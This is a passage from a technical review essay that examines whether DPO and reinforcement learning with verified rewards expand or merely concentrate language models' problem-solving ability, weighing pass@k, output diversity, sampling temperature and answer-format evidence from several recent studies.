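A model can lose diversity by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model gives eight correct answers and eight wrong ones that all differ, and tuning turns all 16 into correct answers. The answers are then less diverse, but this is an improvement because the wrong ones are gone.

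Karouzos and colleagues try to separate this effect from real narrowing. They calculate diversity over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone. They count a fall in diversity among the correct answers as narrowing and attribute the rest of the fall across all 16 to the removal of errors.

On HumanEval, overall diversity fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.318. Diversity among correct answers fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop of 0.032. Narrowing among correct answers therefore made up about 10% of the loss, and the other 90% came from errors. On MBPP, the drops were 0.222 overall and 0.138 among correct answers, so narrowing made up 62%.

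The paper's summary gives the share due to narrowing as less than 10% for HumanEval, 57–64% for the mathematics tasks, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure does not match the diversity scores listed for the finished Instruct model. By those scores, 38% is the share due to errors.

This method helps us judge whether a loss of variety is a concern, but not how pass@k changed, because pass@k depends on the total probability of correct answers and not on how varied they are.

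The rest of the diversity loss also may not all come from removed errors, because wrong answers can become more alike without becoming rarer. This seems to have happened when Instruct went through DPO on MATH-Geometry. Overall diversity fell from 0.179 to 0.096, and diversity among correct answers fell from 0.140 to 0.082. By the method's logic, about 30% of the loss came from removing errors. But accuracy fell from 26.5% to 23.0%, so the model was making more errors, and those errors had become more uniform.

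The CRUXEval results show most clearly why pass@k should not be inferred from a diversity score. DPO reduced diversity more on CRUXEval than on any other task, from 0.218 to 0.068, yet pass@16 rose by almost 11 points. Diversity among correct answers fell only slightly, from 0.177 to 0.168. (It can exceed the overall figure because it covers only prompts with at least two correct answers.) Diversity and pass@16 may have moved in opposite directions because the diversity measure compares whole texts. Two explanations of the same piece of code may be nearly identical except for the final value, which determines whether the answer is correct.

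The same mismatch between diversity and pass@k appears on a larger scale after SFT. The Instruct model after SFT had 38% less diversity than the base model but a higher pass@16 on seven of the eight tasks, all except TruthfulQA.

Diversity seems to matter when two models are equally accurate. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without reasoning, which cut its single-answer accuracy on MATH-Algebra to 49%. An Olmo model trained from the base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics also scored 49%, but its correct answers were twice as diverse. With 16 attempts, it solved 79.2% of the problems, compared with 68.2% for the Think model. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. This is only one pair of models, and the Think model wasn't trained to answer without reasoning, but an 11-point gap in pass@16 is large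 for models with the same single-answer accuracy.

The same experiment tested whether Think's answers were so alike because the model reasoned before answering. For the mathematics and code tasks, this was evidently not the cause, because skipping the reasoning reduced accuracy without restoring diversity. The paper makes the same claim about every task, but its diversity scores for the three summary tasks rose when the reasoning was skipped. On one set of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety was probably undesirable.

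Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference-tuned models were more diverse than others when the researchers counted only high-quality outputs. Base models produce more variety overall, but much of it comes from poor outputs.

### When the preferred answer is the correct one

DPO can also raise pass@k more than it raises the score on a single answer. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Li and Lu (2024) fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters, on GSM8K and then sampled five solutions to each training question. To form DPO pairs, they treated solutions with the right final answer as preferred and those with a wrong answer as rejected.

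On held-out problems, DPO barely improved the score for one greedy answer but raised pass@10 markedly. The tuned model also produced more distinct correct solutions to the training questions, which Wang and colleagues wanted for another round of SFT. They conclude that DPO made the model's solutions better and more varied.

This matches the version of the two-route example in which judges chose by correctness and pass@64 did not fall. The labels in the Flan-T5 experiment never contradict the answer key, so training doesn't favor a style of solution on problems where that style gives the wrong answer. In this respect, the training is more like RLVR than like learning from people's tastes.

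But the experiment may exaggerate the contrast between the two scores. The single answers were decoded greedily, while the ten attempts were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. DPO could have made sampled answers much more reliable without changing many of the greedy ones. For example, if it raised the success rate of a sampled answer from 10% to 15%, pass@10 would rise from 65% to 80% even if the answers became no more varied. Measuring pass@1 at a temperature of 0.7 would have shown whether this happened.

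The model is also small and had just been through SFT on a narrow set of problems. DPO may have undone some of the overconfidence that such training creates. Karouzos and colleagues suggest something similar for Olmo 3 on GSM8K, the one task where DPO increased Instruct's diversity and both of its scores also improved.

In many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model is right more often, so the pairs carry some information about correctness, but they also teach the large model's style. Mixed results are about what one would expect from such data. We may not learn much from these results about RLHF with human raters. Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced diversity, but these pass@k measurements do not cover it.

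### Beyond 16 samples

The finished Olmo models usually beat their base model even with 16 attempts. Instruct has the higher pass@16 on six of the eight tasks. On MATH-Geometry, it solves 63.3% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, the base model leads by 28.5% to 19.6%, but it also does better with one attempt.

MBPP is the only one of the eight tasks on which Instruct starts ahead of the base model and ends up behind:

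| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Finished Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 48.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| 16 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

The final difference is only four problems out of 500, but the trend is steady. The base model gained 3.1 points between k = 10 and k = 16, twice as much as Instruct did. At k = 16, Instruct was still 0.8 points ahead of the base model before DPO and 0.4 points behind it after. These figures are consistent with a small loss from preference tuning but are too close to establish one.

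Overlap between the tuning data and the tests is a reason to be cautious about the six tasks where Instruct leads. Karouzos and colleagues searched the tuning data for 13-word sequences that also appear in the tests. They found an overlap of 7% to 30% for HumanEval, CRUXEval, IFEval and both MATH tasks. These are the five tasks on which Instruct has a clear lead at k = 16. On the three tasks with little overlap, Instruct is 0.4 points ahead (GSM8K), 0.8 behind (MBPP) and 8.9 behind (TruthfulQA).

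Some of the gains on the other five may therefore come from familiar test material, but there are other possible reasons. Both models solve about 95% of GSM8K, which leaves little room for a lead, and the finished Think model beats the base model on MBPP by four points. The base model solves only 14% of HumanEval problems in 16 attempts but 54% of MBPP, so it probably fails HumanEval more often because of the expected format than because of the programming.

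Sixteen attempts are too few to measure rare successes well. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has only a 15% chance of solving it in 16 attempts, but a 92% chance in 256. If tuning made such problems ten times harder, pass@16 would hardly change. On HumanEval, DPO's advantage for Instruct shrinks from 9.9 points at k = 1 to 5.5 at k = 5, 2.8 at k = 10 and 0.7 at k = 16, which is a single problem. With more attempts, the advantage might disappear or reverse, or it may be shrinking only because few problems remain for either model to solve.

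Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning seem to be rare at k = 100 or more. Brown and colleagues come closest, with pass@k curves for the Llama-3-8B base model and its Instruct version at up to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH and competitive programming. They observe that curves for models from the same family have about the same shape when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale, but are shifted left or right of one another.

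If that holds exactly for two models, their curves never cross. One model with k samples does as well as the other with some fixed multiple of k. If the multiple were ten, 10 samples from the better model would match 100 from the other, and 100 would match 1,000. Tuning that shifted the whole curve in this way would reduce the number of samples needed without reducing coverage at high k.

However, the match in shape is only approximate, and it could hide a late crossover between two models that both solve nearly every problem. That is a real possibility on MATH, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98.44% coverage and lucky guesses also help with so many samples. The programming problems offer a better test, but comparing the base model with Instruct still includes the effects of all the training between them, so it can't isolate preference tuning.

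Olmo 3 would allow a much cleaner comparison because its checkpoints from just before and just after DPO are public. Drawing 1,000 samples per MBPP problem from each checkpoint would produce a million short programs in total, which the benchmark's tests can grade automatically. The results would show whether the six-problem drop at k = 16 grows, disappears or was only noise.

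## Whether training on verified answers adds ability or only concentrates it

RLVR shows more clearly than preference tuning how training affects ability, because its reward doesn't depend on judges' tastes. Most comparisons at k = 100 or more come from RLVR, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Some think RLVR only concentrates probability on solutions the starting model could already produce, which raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k flat or lower. Others think it can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

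The problems a model can solve depend on how many samples it is allowed, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, check whether it solves each problem at least once in a stated number of samples. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on that problem, at the 95% confidence level.

### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

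DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported signs of concentration, but only for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks, according to Yue and colleagues. Their own study made the question prominent because it was much broader. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on visual mathematics. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt and sampling settings.

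The tuned models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was much the same on programming and visual problems.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the model's scores over that run, in percent. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

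| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The best-known result from this run is that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. The scores on new problems are more informative. On those problems, the first 150 steps produced over 80% of the total gain in pass@1 but only about 15% of the loss in pass@256. The rest of the loss came later, when the model was mainly getting better at problems it had already trained on.

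After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly fallen. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO's scores at that step with those of five other reinforcement learning algorithms. The models trained with three of the six algorithms had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500. The decline therefore seems to depend on how long training continues, and does not automatically follow from rewarding correct answers.

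A tuned model could have a lower pass@k and still solve some problems that its base model can't, but Yue and colleagues found few such cases. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including only one that the base model hadn't solved. The manual checks of reasoning described earlier make it unlikely that the base model's extra successes were all luck.

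Yue and colleagues next tested whether the base model could have written the tuned model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half on (geometric) average. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 of its own solutions and 16 from the tuned model. The tuned model's solutions had perplexities about as low as those of the base model's most typical solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's reasoning was already available in the base model.

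The test is too weak to support that conclusion. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on an idea that the base model would produce once in a million attempts, and that one token expresses the choice. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The test shows that the base model generally gives the tuned model's writing high probability, but it could easily miss a new idea.

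Distillation is a form of SFT in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. This shows that pass@k at large k can still rise, so the other results can't be explained by the base model having already solved every solvable problem. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't produce new reasoning.

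### Problems gained and lost at thousands of samples

Wu and colleagues drew far more samples per question, mostly between 1,024 and 8,192. They counted how many questions each tuned model gained and lost compared with its starting model, on tests of mathematics, programming, science, logic and factual knowledge. They mainly studied ProRL, a project that used long training runs and several methods to keep the model exploring.

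| Tuned model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, though the Phi-4 result could easily be due to chance. The two larger models, at 14 billion parameters, could still solve about 99% of the questions that their starting models could solve, so "concentration" describes them better than "shrinkage".

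Some of ProRL's losses may not be losses of reasoning ability. On AIME 2024, its starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL-v1 solved 83.3%. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would solve practically all the problems in that many attempts, so a model can score lower simply because it tries fewer different answers.

ProRL does vary its answers less. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of its final answers, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more answers. It fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after training, while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. (The model's token-by-token choices became slightly more varied, so a model can word its reasoning in more ways and still arrive at fewer answers.)

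### Solutions that a tuned model stops trying

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoid the guessing problem by using Countdown, a task in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. The model has to write out the whole expression, and a program can list every valid solution, so the researchers know exactly which solutions a model never finds.

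One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 new puzzles.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

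Whether training raised or lowered pass@256 depends on the starting point. It rose from 0.228 to 0.385 over the whole run, but fell from 0.596 at step 50 to 0.385 at the end. Zhou and Li measure from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the untuned model's answers were in a valid format. Early training probably taught the model that format, which alone would let it solve many more puzzles.

Training clearly concentrated the model's ability after step 50. By then the model had solved 91 puzzles. At step 275 it could still solve 58 of them but no new ones, and the other 33 stayed unsolved even with 2,048 samples each. If chance alone had changed which puzzles it solved, it would have gained some too.

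*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that a model can have a high pass@8 while repeating the same correct solution. On the 58 puzzles that the Countdown model solved both before and after training, the average share of valid solutions it found fell from 0.564 to 0.286.

Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to complete the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. They began the answer for the model with just a first number and operation, such as "4 ×". They used 28 openings that the model had produced at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given these openings, the model reached a valid solution 53% of the time at step 275, compared with 48% at step 50.

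When a workable opening was inserted into the model's failed attempts at the lost puzzles, it found a solution using that opening 18% of the time, compared with about 4% for choosing the remaining steps at random. The model evidently still had much of the ability, so the fall in pass@256 overstates how much it had lost.

### Facts that a model already knew

Factual questions are a good test of the concentration view because a model usually can't reason its way to a fact it has never seen. *Beyond Reasoning* trained three models to answer such questions without writing out any reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. A larger model provided the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. This is less exact than a unit test, but its judgments matched people's on 92% of 200 sampled answers.

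Llama-3.1-8B's greedy accuracy on Natural Questions, one of the test sets, rose from 30% to 46%. The tuned models often did as well with one or two samples as the starting models did with 16 or 32, but the gap between them had nearly closed by 256 samples.

A model that repeatedly fails a question may still know the answer. Among questions that a starting model got wrong with greedy decoding, the tuned model corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 earlier samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. Training had not covered these facts, so unless the tuned model had become better at guessing, it must have stored them before tuning.

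This finding supports the concentration view, but it makes large-k comparisons harder to interpret. If a starting model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in 128 samples, then a problem that only the tuned model solves may not show a new ability either.

The questions with no early successes were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced, on average, about 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The models occasionally found a correct answer to one of these questions during training, and the reward then made that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore make use of successes too rare to appear in a test with 128 samples.

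### Longer training from a stronger start

The case that training on verified answers adds ability rests partly on longer and more varied training. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on about 49,000 mathematics problems, then on 8,520 programming problems. They raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and in later stages of the mathematics training they dropped problems that the model already solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts.

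The mathematics training alone raised the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 39.0% to 53.6%, and the larger one's from 50.2% to 67.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench also rose from 37.6% to 44.4% before any training on code. These scores are single-attempt averages, so concentration could explain the gains. But the tuned models also kept a consistent advantage in pass@k from k = 64 to k = 1,024, which is evidence that training added ability. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve problems they could not solve before.

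The two Nemotron-1 models in the earlier table appear to be the same ones, and there they lose slightly more questions than they gain. Both findings may be right. Wu and colleagues used up to 8,192 samples for mathematics, and a starting model that is still behind after 1,024 samples may have caught up by 8,192. They also used a broader set of tests, and the losses they found at this scale are small.

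The ProRL paper argued that the earlier negative results came from subjects, mainly mathematics, in which the starting models were already heavily trained, and that RLVR could add much more elsewhere. Data from Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, support this only in part. Outside mathematics, ProRL-v2 solved 39 questions that its starting model did not, but failed 113 that the starting model solved. In mathematics, the counts were 9 and 62.

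Results differ more sharply on individual tasks. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, as expected if training only concentrated existing ability. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, including a version of graph coloring with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. The same training run seems to have expanded what the model could do on some tasks and reduced it on others.

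### Agents that search for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suspected that tool use affects whether training adds ability. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to look up the director and then search for that person. If it may search only once, it has to rely on memory for the rest, however many attempts it gets. They therefore used pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can include up to T rounds of tool use.

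They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that each required two searches. In half of them, the second search depended on the result of the first. They then tested the model on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 mathematics problems to be solved without tools, allowing 64 attempts at each.

On the questions with dependent searches, the starting model was ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The curves crossed near k = 4, and at k = 64 the tuned model solved 81 questions and the starting model 77. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues infer that training had added abilities the starting model would lack however many attempts it had.

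These counts are too small to establish that training added ability. The tuned model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Including the questions with independent searches, which also split five to one, lowers that probability to about 4%, so chance becomes a less likely explanation. But the starting model may already have been able to answer some of the gained questions, since a model with a 2% success rate on a question would miss it in all 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

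Both the starting model and the tuned model stopped benefiting from extra searches after two, so the tuned model had not learned to search in longer chains. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training mostly shifted probability among strategies that the starting model already used. If so, shifting probability can raise pass@64 as well as lower it. For example, increasing the chance of success on each sample from 0.5% to 5% raises pass@64, even if the model learns no new strategy.

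Oddly, the tuned model also did worse on its first attempt at the kind of question it had trained on. Its searches became slightly more varied, with about 45 different search sequences in 64 attempts compared with 40 before. This looks more like the result of training that encouraged exploration than the usual trade of breadth for reliability.

### A few solutions from a teacher

If a model never solves a problem during training, RLVR has no success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this by teaching the model a few solutions first. They sampled the model up to 256 times on each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these. They trained the model on those solutions with SFT, then on problems of suitable difficulty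 with GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models.

The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In total, the starting models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before. The net gain of 188 problems is large and hard to attribute to chance.

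But the method includes a little distillation, so the gain doesn't show what rewards alone can do. Cai and colleagues compare the method only with the starting models and plain RLVR. Comparing it also with models that received the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning would show how much each part contributes.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning to present an answer properly. In this experiment, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solves only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 50%. A problem with the prompt, answer format or length limit seems a likelier cause than a lack of mathematical ability, because Wen and colleagues had trusted the same DeepSeek model to judge other models' mathematical reasoning. Training on 60 to 103 teacher solutions per model could plausibly fix such a problem but could hardly teach much new mathematics.

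### What decides the result

The effect of training depends heavily on the starting model. Cai and colleagues' results for plain RLVR show this better than their main result because they include five models and the same three benchmarks. Pass@256 changed by −0.5 points on average, but Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 15. Researchers who tested only one of these two models would have reached a confident conclusion, but its direction would have depended on which model they chose.

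Earlier training stages may help explain such differences. Zhou and Li tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on six mathematics benchmarks after each stage of its tuning. DPO raised average pass@1 from 0.447 to 0.508 and left pass@64 almost unchanged. RLVR, the next stage, raised pass@1 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828. Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from base model to RLVR, gained more from RLVR on pass@1, from 0.379 to 0.510, but its pass@64 barely moved, from 0.754 to 0.760. The two families also differ in their data and training methods, so this comparison can't show that the extra stages caused the difference.

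Training length has a clearer effect, at least within a single narrow run. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. By the end, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Yue and colleagues' run also got worse as training continued.

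This seems to conflict with the idea that longer training leads to expansion, but the long runs that reported expansion also used more varied problems, harder problems or measures to preserve exploration. Gains and losses both rose by 12 between ProRL's two versions. None of these studies varied only the breadth of the training problems. In the experiment described earlier, training on hard problems raised pass@128 and training on easy ones lowered it, which suggests that the choice of problems may matter more than the number of steps.

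Zhai and colleagues found gains on search questions but no change in mathematics. This is limited evidence that the type of task matters, because their model was trained on search questions and not on mathematics. ProRL provides better evidence, because one model with one training history improved on some puzzles and got worse on others. It isn't clear how the two groups of puzzles differ.

Two studies compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same problems, with opposite results. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 103,000 mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement learning method DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. On Zhai and colleagues' dependent searches, however, SFT reduced the number of questions solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 73, while reinforcement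 learning raised it to 81. The two tuned models differed on ten questions. The reinforcement learning model solved nine of these and the SFT model one, a split that would be unusual by chance.

The likely reason is what the SFT examples contained. A large, varied set of worked solutions gives a model more to learn from than a reward of 1 or 0. But Zhai and colleagues used just 200 examples, built from the questions' reference annotations, and their SFT model's searches became much more alike. Its 64 attempts produced about 15 different sequences instead of 40. A narrow set of examples can concentrate a model's behavior even more than rewards do, so it would be wrong to conclude that SFT adds ability and reinforcement learning only concentrates it.

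The answer also depends on k. A tuned model may lead its starting model at k = 64 but not at k = 1,024, because the starting model may gain more from the extra attempts. However, with thousands of attempts, lucky guesses begin to raise pass@k, so values of k that large are most informative on tasks like Countdown, where a correct answer is hard to guess.

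## Whether the comparison is fair: temperature, prompt, format and number of samples

Yue et al. and Karouzos et al. used the same prompts and sampling settings for their base and tuned models. This may still be unfair, because settings that suit one model may not suit the other. If two pass@k curves cross only because of the settings, the crossover is poor evidence of a difference in ability.

### Equal temperature is not equal spread

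Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and near zero the model almost always produces the most probable one.

Suppose a base model can open a solution in two ways, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6, as both studies did, changes these to 0.91 and 0.09. If tuning has moved the model's probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, the same temperature changes them to 0.9985 and 0.0015. Tuning therefore makes the second opening ten times rarer at a temperature of 1, but about 60 times rarer at 0.6. The tuned model would need a temperature of about 1.7 to match the base model's 0.91 and 0.09.

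Both studies also set a limit called top-p to 0.95. The software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a combined probability of 0.95 and drops the rest. In the example, this leaves the base model with both openings and the tuned model with only one. The tuned model would never produce the second opening, however many samples were drawn, even though it gives that opening a 2% chance.

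The best temperature for a test set also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that the best temperature can change with k only because different problems respond differently to temperature. On any one problem, the temperature with the highest success rate is best for every k. The usual explanation, that more attempts reward variety, is therefore incomplete.

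In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.25 + 0.15T, where T is the temperature, from 0 to 1. With one attempt, the best temperature is 0, because raising it lowers success on the easy problems more than it raises success on the hard ones. With more attempts, the model solves the easy problems anyway and the hard ones matter more, so the best temperature rises to 0.32 at k = 3, 0.54 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 10. In another of Jeong's examples, with a different mix of problems, the best temperature instead falls as k grows, from 1 at k = 1 to 0.72 at k = 3.

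Jeong's paper is purely mathematical, but *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on four models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak, which was at temperature zero if the greedy answer was right and at a higher temperature if it was wrong. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Choosing one temperature for each k recovered much of that gain, so a fair comparison doesn't need a mixture.

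### Raising the tuned model's temperature

Yue and colleagues tested whether the tuned model's narrower sampling explained the crossovers they found. They measured entropy, a model's average uncertainty about its next token, and raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the tuned model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

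This is good evidence that the crossover was not just an effect of temperature, though it comes from a single pair of models. Matching average entropy also doesn't restore the spread at every step. Only a few tokens in a solution determine the approach, and a higher temperature can add errors in the routine ones before it brings back a lost approach. However, Yue and colleagues also tried a range of temperatures. The base model got worse above 1.0, but the tuned model's scores were fairly stable, so a better setting probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

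*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also found that temperature had little effect. It tested a Qwen3-4B model, trained with reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems. Pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, a range of about four problems. It was higher, at 67.5%, for a hybrid that sampled from the base model wherever the base and tuned models agreed and used the tuned model's top token wherever they disagreed. The sampling method can therefore matter more than the temperature, although the hybrid also drew on the base model.

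Temperature can matter more for the starting model than for the tuned one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. Polaris stayed ahead with up to 128 samples per question. But when the researchers combined samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, Qwen3-4B caught up, with each model failing on three questions.

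Karouzos and colleagues sampled the Olmo 3 base model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature is 1.0. They found that output diversity was 11% lower on average than at the recommended settings, a small difference compared with the 62% that the Think version lost in SFT. But on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the difference was 32%, the largest on any task. MBPP is also where the final Instruct model was four problems behind the base model at k = 16. That gap could easily grow or disappear if the base model were sampled at 1.0.

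None of these studies uses the best temperature at every k for the base model and its tuned version separately. On the evidence so far, temperature explains some of the base models' lead at large k, but probably not most of it.

### Formats that the base model has not learned

A base model can also fail because it doesn't present its answer in the way the checker expects. The table gives an example from Olmo 3, with scores in percent on two sets of Python problems. It compares the base model with two checkpoints trained directly from it by reinforcement learning on code. The version 3.1 checkpoint was trained for longer.

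| Model | HumanEval, k = 1 | HumanEval, k = 16 | MBPP, k = 1 | MBPP, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6 | 14.0 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| RL-Zero-Code | 2.7 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 53.2 |
| RL-Zero-Code 3.1 | 66.5 | 89.6 | 25.4 | 53.2 |

The longer training raised pass@1 about 40-fold on HumanEval but by only 1.5 points on MBPP. If it had made the model much better at programming, the MBPP score should have risen more, so most of the HumanEval gain probably comes from learning the format.

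The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), supports this, giving the same base model a score of 49.1% on HumanEval when the prompt includes three worked examples. Adding the examples, without any training, therefore closes about 47 points of the 65-point gap between the base model and version 3.1. Some of the remaining 17 or so points may reflect real skill, but it is hard to tell how much because the two tests used different prompts and top-p settings.

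Grading may matter too. In another table, Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model's average accuracy on HumanEval, over 16 samples, is 18%. This is inconsistent with a pass@16 of 14.0%, because average accuracy can't be higher than the share of problems solved at least once. Perhaps they used different rules for the two tables when extracting code from the model's answers.

Learning the answer format can raise pass@1 much more than pass@256. Let f be the probability that an answer has a form the checker accepts, and s the probability that such an answer is correct. The success rate per sample is then f × s. Suppose f is 0.03 and s is 0.5 on every problem, and training raises f to 1 without changing s. Pass@1 rises from 0.015 to 0.5, while pass@256 rises only from 0.98 to 1. The model has only learned how to present its answers, but the scores change just as they would if training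 had concentrated its existing problem-solving ability.

Format failures can't explain why a base model scores higher than the tuned model at large k, because they lower the base model's score. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of the base model's prompt and used the same prompt as in the tuned model's training. They found that the base model often gave unformatted or nonsensical answers. A better prompt would probably have raised its pass@k curve and moved the crossover point to a smaller k.

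Format may also explain part of the tuned model's early gains. In the paper's own training run, pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 steps and by only two more points in the next 300. One would expect this pattern if the model was mostly learning the format, although it could have other causes.

Worked examples show the model an approach as well as a format, which could make its attempts more alike and limit its score at large k. Testing each model with and without examples would show whether this happens.

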